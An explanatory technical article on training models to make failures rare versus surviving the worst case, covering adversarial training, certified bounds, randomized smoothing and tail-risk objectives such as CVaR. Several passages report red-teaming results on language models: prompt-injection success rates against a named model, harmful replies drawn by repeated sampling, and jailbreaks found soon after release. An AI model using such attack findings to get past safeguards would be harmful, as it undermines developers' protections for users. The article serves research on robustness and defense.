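# Training against the volume of bad behavior or against its worst case

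## What is the difference between failing rarely and surviving the worst case?

Safety training discourages a machine learning model from producing outputs its developers do not want, such as a wrong label on a road sign or instructions for making a poison. Developers can try to make bad outputs rare by penalizing them across a large collection of typical inputs, or they can look for the input on which the model does worst and train until it behaves well even there. Most training optimizes average performance, and the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) warns that good average performance can leave rare, very harmful events uncontrolled. Worst-case training targets those events directly, but it is harder to carry out and usually reduces ordinary performance somewhat.

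### The two objectives

Write $M_\theta$ for a model whose adjustable numbers, its parameters, are $\theta$. Write $x$ for an input, which might be a photograph or a prompt (the text a user sends to a language model). Let $C$ be a check that returns 1 for an output the model must not produce and 0 for any other. The bad set is then

$$B_\theta = \{x : C(M_\theta(x)) = 1\}.$$

Measuring the size of this set takes a probability distribution $D$ over inputs, meaning a rule for how likely each input is to turn up. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the chance that an input drawn from $D$ lands in the bad set. This is the failure probability, and training for rarity means choosing parameters that make it small:

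$$\min_\theta \; \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[x \in B_\theta].$$

In practice, developers lower a smoother proxy, the average over $D$ of a loss $L(\theta, x)$ that grows as the output gets worse.

The worst-case objective replaces the distribution with a set $S$ of allowed inputs and looks only at the highest loss in it:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in S} \; L(\theta, x).$$

Surviving the worst case does not depend on how likely each input is. An input that would turn up by chance once in a trillion years counts as much as one that turns up every minute.

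Suppose every bad output has a loss above some threshold. A model whose worst-case loss over $S$ stays below that threshold has no bad inputs in $S$, so its failure probability is zero under every distribution on $S$. But a failure probability of one in a billion under $D$ doesn't rule out bad inputs, and a different distribution could put all its weight on them. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the conditions under which it was measured. For example, VentureBeat reported results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, against Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic released in February 2026. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

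One reason to settle for making failures rare is that worst-case training can be overly conservative. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue that it gives up accuracy on ordinary inputs to handle a few unusual ones. Whether rarity is enough also depends on the harm. The Alignment Research Center reserves "catastrophic" for behavior that must never occur in the real world, and classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic. Harms like this add up, so halving their frequency matters a lot. For a harm that must never happen even once, a low frequency helps only if it is low enough that the harm never occurs across all uses of the model, including use by people trying to cause it.

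### Three places to take an average

The phrase "failure probability" is ambiguous unless we specify what is random. In the formula above, only the prompt is random. Wu and Hilton use models that always output the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same prompt always gives the same result.

Work on image classifiers often fixes one photograph $x$, with its correct label $y$, and draws a random perturbation $\delta$, a small change to the pixels, from a distribution $r$. If $h$ is the classifier, the error probability around that photograph is

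$$\Pr_{\delta \sim r}\,[h(x+\delta) \neq y].$$

Robey and colleagues build their method on this quantity.

Language models add another source of chance because they normally sample their words, so they can answer the same prompt differently. The bad set then consists of prompt-output pairs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability, $p(x)$, as the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behavior.

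Testing one reply per prompt can miss many rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no added trick to get around the training. They compared one reply, produced by always choosing the most likely next word, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful single reply to 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% drew at least one harmful reply among the 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge graded the replies. With this many samples, even one false alarm per 10,000 harmless replies would wrongly mark more than half of the requests as having drawn a harmful reply. Olmo-3-7B's low figure suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, but the exact percentages should still be treated with some caution.

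Where the average sits matters to an attacker. Take two language models with the same overall failure probability, one in 1,000:

1. One model has an elicitation probability of 0.001 on every prompt. Anyone who repeats a request a thousand times will probably get what they want, but no prompt works reliably.
2. The other model is perfectly safe on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and always fails on the remaining one. Most users never see a failure, and anyone who knows a bad prompt gets one every time.

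The average over both prompts and outputs is the same for these two models, but the highest elicitation probability is 0.001 for one and 1 for the other. Jones and colleagues therefore track the highest elicitation probability among a batch of prompts separately from the chance that the batch produces at least one failure.

Ordinary adversarial training, the standard worst-case method, contains an average too. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form most later work uses:

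$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes to an image. The maximum picks the worst allowed change to each image, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the resulting losses over all the images. A low value means that most images withstand their worst allowed change, though some can still fail. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against a strong iterative attack. That accuracy is itself a frequency, the share of photographs the network still classified correctly. Other objectives fall between the average and the maximum, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over a specified worst fraction of cases.

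### Bounds on a maximum that nobody can compute

The set $S$ is the threat model, meaning the changes we assume an attacker can make. For images, a common choice lets the attacker change each pixel's value by at most 8/255 of its range, on the assumption that a person would hardly notice. Any guarantee covers only the changes in $S$, so a network that withstands all of these pixel changes may still misclassify the same photograph after someone rotates it.

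Attacks on language models have no natural limit of this kind. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that image researchers limit the size of the change because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. A harmful answer from a language model is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so researchers nearly always let the attacker write any prompt.

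Even for a small, well-defined $S$, finding the exact maximum is generally intractable, as Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, explain. Training has to use a number below it or a number above it:

$$L(\theta, x') \;\le\; \max_{x \in S} L(\theta, x) \;\le\; U(\theta).$$

The lower bound comes from search, since the loss on any input $x'$ in the set is at most the maximum. Adversarial training looks for the $x'$ with the highest loss it can find, then trains the model on it. For images, the search usually starts at a random point in the set, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back into the set if the step went outside, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that the search comes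 close to the maximum, but they acknowledge that it cannot rule out an isolated input with a much higher loss.

Certified training lowers $U(\theta)$, a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. It computes the bound by passing the whole allowed set of inputs through the network at once, for instance by tracking an interval of possible values for every number the network computes. The bound can be too high because the intervals also include values that no real input produces. In a toy network from Müller and colleagues, the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one, so the network is robust. The interval calculation can't prove this, because it only shows that the wrong class scores at most 0.6 above the right one.

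Pushing down a lower bound can leave the true maximum high if the search missed something. Pushing down an upper bound eventually forces the maximum down, but it may reduce accuracy by making the network robust to combinations of values that cannot occur. For language models, the lower bound tends to be poor. Text changes in discrete steps, so searches that follow the loss uphill are inefficient, and Rando and colleagues report that people still beat automated methods at finding the worst prompts.

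### Random tries and deliberate search

A system that rarely fails can still be likely to fail at least once over many uses. If each use fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Failure probability per try | At least one failure in 1,000 tries | At least one failure in 1 million tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 63% | practically certain |
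| 1 in 1 million | about 0.1% | about 63% |

The chance of at least one failure is about 63% when the number of tries, $n$, is large and each try has a $1/n$ chance of failing. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, state that $1-(1-1/n)^n$ approaches $1-1/e$, or about 0.632, as $n$ grows.

The 0.1% in the table is a problem for developers. A safety test with 1,000 random prompts will almost always miss a one-in-a-million failure, but the deployed model handles far more than 1,000 prompts. At a million queries a day, the scale Angell and colleagues use as an illustration, it produces one harmful output a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. At a billion queries a day, it produces about a thousand.

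The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of producing a failure, which is often untrue in practice. At the single-attempt rate of 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, a breach would be virtually certain within 200 independent attempts. VentureBeat gives a rate of 78.6% for the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A likely explanation is that some of the attacked situations give way quickly and others hold almost every time. Applying the average rate to all of them overstates how fast repeated attempts succeed in the resistant situations and understates it in the weak ones.

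These failure probabilities assume that inputs are drawn at random from $D$, but an attacker can search for bad ones. The attacker needs only one bad input within reach of the search, and can then reuse it or share it. Cutting the failure probability from one in 1,000 to one in a million prevents 99.9% of the failures ordinary users would have met. It does nothing to stop the attacker if the remaining bad inputs are the ones the search finds first, but it may help a great deal if they are hard to find.

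### What it means for robustness to generalize

Researchers say that robustness "generalizes" when it extends past the cases used in training, but they use the word for three quite different extensions.

The mildest change is from training data to fresh data of the same kind, such as new photographs under the same allowed perturbations. Even then, good performance can be harder to achieve in the worst case than on average. Robey and colleagues cite problems in which a learner can reach good average performance from a finite sample, but not good worst-case performance. They show that a relaxed objective, which ignores a small fraction of perturbations, needs no more data than ordinary learning. Schwarzer and Niekum built tests in which the evaluation set usually lacked a small group of high-failure inputs, while the larger deployment set contained about three of them on average. Forecasts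 made from an evaluation set that lacks such a group are too low, even though both sets come from the same distribution.

Robustness to one attack can also extend to a stronger search over the same allowed inputs, with more steps, more starting points or a better algorithm. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network able to withstand their search would withstand any attack that uses only the slope of the loss. Five years later Müller and colleagues noted that networks trained this way sometimes still fell to stronger or different attacks. A proof that no allowed input causes a failure would settle the matter. Without a proof, a sensible measure of robustness is how much effort a successful attack takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures this for language models by counting the attacker's computation. It covers three existing attack families but not attacks tailored to a particular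 defense, which would probably make the models look less robust.

Protection is hardest to extend to a novel attack, one of a kind that training did not use. A low failure probability holds only for $D$ and a low maximum only for $S$, so protection against anything else has to be a side effect of what the model learned. Wu and Hilton, drawing on earlier work with both images and language models, describe the transfer between different search methods as generally weak. Deployed models repeatedly face novel attacks. The Alignment Research Center observes that users often find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, shortly after a release.

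With language models, distinguishing a stronger search from a novel attack takes some care. If the allowed set contains every possible prompt, then any new trick is formally just a better search of the same set, and Rando and colleagues note that no universal standard exists for what counts as novel. In practice, researchers can compare an attack with what the training search covered. Suppose developers train a model against strings of nonsense characters added to a request. A longer hunt for such strings is a stronger search, while a role-playing story that leads the model to the same answer is a novel attack. To test whether either objective protects against novel attacks, an experimenter has to exclude whole families of attack from training. Holding back a few examples from each family would measure only the mildest kind of generalization.

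## If bad inputs are rare, are they also hard to reach?

Making failures rarer slows down an attacker who searches for them only if the remaining bad inputs also become harder to reach. We can measure both properties for photographs. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions, with each value scaled here to run from 0 to 1. The distance between two photographs is the straight-line distance between their points. We measure how rare failures are by the probability that random noise causes one, and how hard they are to reach by the distance from a photograph to the nearest one. With this many dimensions, a classifier can label a photograph correctly after nearly all random changes of a given length and still fail on a deliberately chosen change a twentieth as long.

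### How far away a rare error can be

Gaussian noise of width $s$ adds an independent random amount to each of $n$ numbers, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The noise has a typical length of $s\sqrt{n}$, which is about 5.5 when $s = 0.1$ and $n = 3{,}072$.

Suppose the errors near a photograph fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the photograph across it, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1. Noise in the other 3,071 directions adds to the total length of the noise but only moves the photograph parallel to the boundary. If 1% of noisy copies cross the boundary, it must be 2.33 standard deviations away, because a bell curve has 1% of its probability beyond that point. The nearest error is therefore at distance 0.23, and an attacker can reach it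 with a change of that length by moving the photograph straight toward the boundary.

Real error sets don't have to be flat. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, deal with this by using a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let $E$ be any set of errors, and let $m$ be the fraction of noisy copies that land in it. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard bell-curve number falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse of that function. Now thicken $E$ by adding every point within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. The theorem gives a minimum for the share of noisy copies $x$ in the thickened set:

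$$\Pr[d(x, E) \le \epsilon] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(m) + \frac{\epsilon}{s}\right).$$

The two sides are equal for half-spaces, which grow the least when thickened. Setting $\epsilon = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$ makes the right-hand side $\Phi(0) = 1/2$. So for any classifier with $m$ below one half, at least half of all noisy copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$ of an error.

| Share of noisy copies that fail ($s = 0.1$) | Greatest possible median distance from a noisy copy to an error |
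|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the failure probability by a factor of ten million, from 1% to one in a billion, raises the ceiling only from 0.23 to 0.60, which is still about a ninth of the length of the noise. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very heavy noise, of width 0.6, the error rate must fall below $10^{-15}$ before the ceiling reaches 5. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a change of length 5 can be almost invisible.

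The nearest error may also be much closer than the ceiling on its distance. If training removes every error around a photograph except a tiny pocket right beside it, the failure probability falls sharply, but the distance to the nearest error stays the same.

The argument on the other side also has a gap, because the theorem covers distances from noisy copies, not from the original photograph. In principle, the errors could form a distant shell around the original, with none near it. Finding out whether real classifiers are like this requires testing them.

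### Measurements on trained classifiers

For each test photograph in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ford and colleagues found the noise width at which a classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies. They compared it with the distance from the original to the nearest error an iterative search could find. For most photographs, that distance was close to the half-space prediction, so distant shells don't seem to be common. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from the prediction the most, with errors somewhat further away than a flat boundary would put them.

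They also measured distances from the noisy copies themselves, with 1,000 copies per photograph, and found that the distances for all five classifiers were already close to the maximum the theorem allows. These classifiers could therefore become only slightly more robust around noisy images unless they made fewer errors in noise.

Even when one kind of mistake is rare, another kind can occur much closer to the original input. Under noise of width 0.08, an ImageNet classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put the nearest "poodle" image at distance 0.246 from the photograph, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an image classified as "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

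A network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is an exception to this pattern. The training made it more resistant to small worst-case changes but less accurate on noise outside its threat model. Noise of width 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round pixel values toward black or white, which removes any change too small to cross the rounding threshold.

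A network can also resist random noise and still be vulnerable to an attacker. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For the typical pair, an attack changed the network's label for about 90% of the test photographs. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable photograph, up to five times as large as the smallest successful attack they had found. Only 2.6% of the vulnerable photographs had their label changed even once. On ImageNet, attacks worked on 94.2% of photographs for ResNet50, a standard network, and random changes up to ten times as large as the attacks changed the label for only 2.5% of those.

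The half-space picture explains why random changes so rarely cause errors. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change five times as long as the distance to a flat boundary would cross it only if the change's component toward the boundary were 11 standard deviations above average. At ten times the distance, about one random change in 70 million would cross a flat boundary. But 41% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 photographs were misclassified at least once in 2,000 tries at that length. Perhaps the attack often missed the nearest error, or the boundary bends around the photograph.

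Sutton and colleagues prove that when a data point is a fixed distance from a locally flat boundary, the chance that bounded random noise causes an error shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Random testing is therefore a very poor way to find such errors.

The evidence is less settled on whether training on noise makes errors harder to reach. Sutton and colleagues found that it did not significantly reduce vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and that it lowered accuracy a lot. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement, though a smaller one than adversarial training produced.

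Kindermans and Staats (2022) report the best result in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They generated 66 million drawings of curves and trained a network to decide whether each curve crosses itself. An attack of length 0.15 cut the network's accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. After training with noise of width 0.08, its accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%.

The amount of clean data probably accounts for much of the difference. Kindermans and Staats never showed their network the same drawing twice, and a program computed every label. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of width 0.15 until it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but its accuracy on noisy test images was only 77.5%. Noise training can't move errors far from an image if the network hasn't learned to handle the noise. For a test photograph whose noisy copies are misclassified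 at the average rate of 22.5%, the theorem says the nearest error is at most 0.11 away.

More data may not be enough to defend against attacks on larger images. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution of their drawings and let the attacker change each pixel by the same amount as before, accuracy under attack was 88.52%. They expect the defense to get harder as the number of dimensions grows.

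### When volume does guarantee the worst case

An ordinary classifier's answer depends on a single point, and that point may be in a tiny pocket of errors. Randomized smoothing changes the classifier so that its answer depends on a volume instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any base classifier $f$, run it on many noisy copies of the input and return the most common label:

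$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr_{\delta \sim N(0,\, s^2 I)}[f(x + \delta) = c].$$

Here $N(0, s^2 I)$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. There can still be a small region right beside the photograph where $f$ is wrong, but too little of the noise lands there to change the majority.

Suppose $f$ returns the label A on a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$, with $p$ above one half. If an attacker shifts $x$ by a distance $r$, all the noisy copies shift with it. How far the guarantee reaches depends on how small this shift can make A's share.

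1. All we know about $f$ is the share $p$, so we have to allow for the $f$ that loses the most from the shift. Cohen and colleagues show that this is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift.
2. For A to hold a share $p$ of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at distance $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$.
3. After the shift, the boundary is only $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p) - r$ from the center of the cloud. The share of A is now $\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/s\right)$.
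4. This is more than one half exactly when $r < s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

So $g$ returns A for every change shorter than the certified radius, $R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1 could alter one color value by its full range, or 1,000 color values by 8 out of 255 steps each.

If a share $m = 1 - p$ of the noisy copies get some other label, then $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ equals $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$, which is the isoperimetric expression again. A typical noisy copy is at most this far from an error of the base classifier, and an attacker must move the input at least this far to change the smoothed classifier's label.

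The guarantee needs a reliable estimate of $p$. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per photograph and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. On ImageNet this took 110 seconds per photograph. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, they only show that $p$ is at least about 0.99993, which limits the radius to $3.8s$. Doubling that radius would take around 500 trillion copies.

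Sutton and colleagues argue that methods like this are computationally inefficient in high dimensions because random noise so rarely reveals an error. That objection seems stronger against using noise to detect vulnerable inputs than against using it for certification. Certification requires showing that a large majority of the base classifier's predictions under noise agree, not finding a rare error, and the formula for the certified radius doesn't include the number of dimensions.

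Wider noise extends the radius for which a smoothed classifier can be certified, but it hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for radius 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an accuracy of 67% on unperturbed photographs. For radius 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out another limit of the certificate in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*: it shows that the label is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that returned the same label on 75% of noisy copies of every possible input would be certified everywhere but useless. An attacker's altered photograph can also be certified with the wrong label.

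### Noise or adversarial examples for the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean photographs usually classifies noisy ones badly, so its majorities are small. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained on noisy copies. Training with noise still matters for newer versions of the method. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), competitive certified accuracy typically relies on it.

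Training on noisy images makes errors rare on average. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) also looked for the small change to each photograph that most reduced the smoothed classifier's confidence in the right label. They then trained the base network on noisy copies of the changed photograph. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5.

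The search has to target the smoothed classifier. When Salman and colleagues attacked the base network instead, as ordinary adversarial training does, the certified results were noticeably worse.

A newer comparison is less favorable to adversarial examples. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, tested several training methods with the same noise width. Their CIFAR-10 results for width 1.0 include these certified accuracies:

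| Certified radius | Trained on noise | Trained on adversarial examples with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.5% | 43.7% |
| 0.25 | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| 0.5 | 36.5% | 36.9% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 30.5% |
| 1.5 | 13.1% | 24.0% |
| 2.5 | 2.3% | 13.4% |

Noise training is better at small radii, and adversarial training is much better at large ones. Salman and colleagues had reported an advantage for adversarial training at every radius. They picked the best of many training settings for each radius, and their noise-trained baseline was also weaker than the noise-trained network of Sun and colleagues. With noise of width 0.25, the baseline certified 60% of photographs at radius 0.25, compared with 66.7% for Sun and colleagues' network.

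The gains at large radii come from photographs that were already easy. A certified radius grows rapidly as the majority approaches 100%. With noise of width 1, raising the share from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much radius as raising it from nothing to 76%. Sun and colleagues found that every specialized training method they tested widened the majorities on easy photographs and did worse than noise training on hard ones. They could match or beat the best average radius on CIFAR-10 with a method that discarded the hard photographs partway through training. Training on adversarial examples is still the better choice here for protection against larger changes, but some photographs are then no longer classified correctly.

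### Why smoothing does not carry over simply to text

Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires inputs made of numbers that can change by any small amount. A prompt is a sequence of words, and we can't add 0.1 to a word. Language models turn words into lists of numbers internally, and we could add Gaussian noise to those. But most points within the certified distance would not correspond to any text, and swapping one word for another could move the input beyond that distance.

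*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a more general recipe that doesn't require Gaussian noise. A designer chooses a way to randomize the input and a matching measure of how far apart two randomized inputs are. For text, we could delete words at random.

Suppose a filter labels 100-word prompts as harmful or harmless by a vote over random copies, each of which keeps only 20 of the words. If an attacker replaces two words, 36% of the copies contain at least one replacement. In the worst case all of those votes flip, so a 99% majority falls to 63% and the label survives. With three replaced words, 49% of the copies are affected and the majority is no longer certain. Deleting four fifths of the prompt from each copy therefore guarantees protection against only two replaced words. Keeping only five words per copy would raise the guarantee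 to twelve replaced words, but five random words are rarely enough to tell whether a request is harmful, whereas a photograph usually remains recognizable under moderate noise.

A guarantee that covers changes to a few words doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole input. Smoothing also needs a small set of labels to vote on. That suits a filter that answers "harmful" or "harmless", but a chat model can word the same reply in many ways, so its sampled replies may have no majority.

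## How can training penalize a fraction of bad outcomes?

Randomized smoothing uses a failure fraction to give a guarantee, but the classifier has to process many noisy copies of every input. Designers can instead try to lower the network's own failure fraction during training, so that a single pass is enough. They then have to decide how much a rare bad outcome should count against many good ones. The options range from the plain average to the maximum.

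*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) defined the fraction in a way that later work adopted. It starts with a property function $s(x)$, which is zero or higher exactly when the network violates some requirement on input $x$. For an image classifier, $s$ can be the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one. In another example, a network gives steering advice to an unmanned aircraft, and a violation would mean a collision. The failure probability, which the paper calls the violation probability, is the chance $I$ that an input drawn from a distribution $p$ has $s(x) \ge 0$.

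Formal verification only determines whether any violation exists, that is, whether $I$ is zero. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications can accept a small risk, and that a network large enough to be useful is usually too large to verify.

Random sampling seldom finds a rare violation, so Webb and colleagues estimate $I$ with adaptive multi-level splitting. The method draws a batch of inputs, keeps the fraction with the highest $s$, and replaces the rest with copies of those. It then moves the copies at random without letting $s$ fall below the cutoff, and repeats these steps until the cutoff reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. If each stage keeps a tenth of the batch, nine stages give an estimate of one in a billion.

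Counting the violations in a sample works for measuring a trained network, but a small change to the parameters usually leaves the count unchanged. The count therefore gives gradient descent no signal, and training has to use a smoother loss.

### Between the average and the maximum

Take one photograph $x$ with label $y$, draw a random perturbation $\delta$ from a distribution $r$, and write $\ell = L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ for the resulting loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a comparison of training methods for probabilistic robustness, give a general form for objectives of this kind:

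$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\,[R(\ell)].$$

The function $R$ reduces all the possible losses around one photograph to a single number. Several choices are available:

- The mean, $\mathbb{E}[\ell]$, gives ordinary training on random perturbations, a technique that goes back at least to 1992.
- The $q$-norm, $(\mathbb{E}[\ell^q])^{1/q}$, which Rice and co-authors proposed for this purpose in 2021, equals the mean at $q = 1$ and gives large losses more influence as $q$ grows.
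- The tilted loss, $\frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{t\ell}]$, does the same with an exponential. It approaches the mean as $t$ approaches zero.
- The quantile is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. It ignores the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over that worst fraction.

Suppose nine of ten equally likely perturbations give a loss of 0.1 and the tenth gives a loss of 5. The table compares this case with one where only one perturbation in 1,000 gives a loss of 5.

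| Objective | Loss of 5 in one case out of 10 | Loss of 5 in one case out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.105 |
| $q$-norm, $q = 2$ | 1.58 | 0.19 |
| $q$-norm, $q = 10$ | 3.97 | 2.51 |
| Tilted loss, $t = 1$ | 2.76 | 0.23 |
| Tilted loss, $t = 10$ | 4.77 | 4.31 |
| Quantile, $\rho = 0.2$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 2.55 | 0.12 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |

Only the maximum is unaffected by how rare the bad perturbation is. A large $q$ or $t$ comes close, but Robey and colleagues point out that the $q$-norm is too hard to evaluate efficiently during training, and that the gradient of the tilted loss becomes unstable for deep networks when $t$ is large. In the first column, the bad perturbation already supplies 94% of the gradient's weight at $t = 1$. Choosing $q$ or $t$ is also hard because it is unclear what robustness a particular value will produce.

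In the limit, both objectives approach the essential supremum, which is the highest loss after we discard any set of perturbations with probability zero. This can be lower than the worst case, because a single bad point with probability zero would not count. The bigger practical problem is that training has to estimate both objectives from samples. Twenty random perturbations will almost never include a one-in-a-million failure, however heavily the formula would weight it.

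The quantile's parameter $\rho$ is easier to interpret. If we score a wrong label as 1 and a right one as 0, the objective becomes

$$\min_h \; \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[\Pr_{\delta \sim r}[h(x+\delta) \ne y] > \rho\Big].$$

This is the share of photographs on which more than a fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations cause an error. With $\rho$ at 1%, a photograph that fails under 0.9% of perturbations counts as a complete success, while one that fails under 1.1% counts the same as one that always fails. The size of the ignored losses also has no effect, so the quantile in the table would still be 0.1 if the loss of 5 rose to 5,000.

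CVaR does respond to the size of the losses that the quantile ignores, and it is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile. We can use it to limit the failure probability. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right label. A misclassified image has a loss of at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69, because the right label can have at most half the probability. So if the average loss over the worst 1% of perturbations is below 0.69, fewer than 1% of perturbations cause an error.

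*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists another measure of the tail, entropic value at risk (EVaR), which a 2024 training method uses in place of CVaR. EVaR is the lowest value, over all positive $t$, of the tilted loss plus $\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{\rho}$, so the designer chooses the fraction $\rho$ instead of the tilt $t$. For the ten losses above and $\rho = 0.2$, EVaR is about 4.34, much closer to the maximum than CVaR is.

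### Training on the worst fraction

Computing CVaR directly would mean sorting the losses to find the worst ones. An equivalent formula replaces the sorting with a search for a single threshold $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(\ell) = \min_\alpha \left\{ \alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - \alpha,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

With the ten losses and $\rho = 0.2$, a threshold of 0.1 gives $0.1 + (0.1 \times 4.9)/0.2 = 2.55$, the average of the two worst losses. Thresholds of 0 and 1 give higher values, 2.95 and 3.

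Robey and colleagues base their training algorithm on this formula. For each batch of photographs, it works as follows:

1. Draw $M$ random perturbations of each photograph and compute the losses. They used $M = 20$.
2. Adjust each photograph's threshold. If more than a fraction $\rho$ of its losses are above $\alpha$, raise $\alpha$, and if fewer are, lower it. Repeat this several times with fresh perturbations.
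3. Change the network's parameters to reduce the amounts by which losses exceed their thresholds. Losses below the threshold contribute nothing to the gradient.

Finding the threshold is a convex problem in one number for any network, so it is much easier than the search in adversarial training. Robey and colleagues therefore describe their algorithm as needing considerably less computation, but the amount depends on how many perturbations it draws. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues measured the time per pass through the training data for a standard network on CIFAR-10. CVaR took 61 seconds, compared with 30 for ordinary adversarial training and 3 for training on random noise.

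Twenty perturbations are also too few to represent a small tail. At $\rho = 0.01$, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing nothing from the worst 1%. The threshold updates become large as well. With the step size of 1 that Robey and colleagues used, one loss above the threshold raises it by 4, while a sample with no losses above it lowers it by 1. After a jump of 4, the threshold may well be above every loss, leaving nothing to train on. This probably explains some of the instability they suspected at small $\rho$.

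They were surprised to find that larger values of $\rho$, up to the 4 they tried, tended to give better probabilistic robustness. When $\rho$ is greater than 1, the share of losses above the threshold is always less than $\rho$, because a share can't exceed 1, so the second step keeps lowering $\alpha$. Once $\alpha$ is below all the losses, every perturbation contributes equally, and the algorithm becomes ordinary noise training with 20 samples per photograph and a smaller learning rate. Good results from this algorithm are therefore not necessarily evidence for concentrating on the tail, since some of the benefit may come from averaging over more noise.

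### What two theorems say about ignoring a fraction

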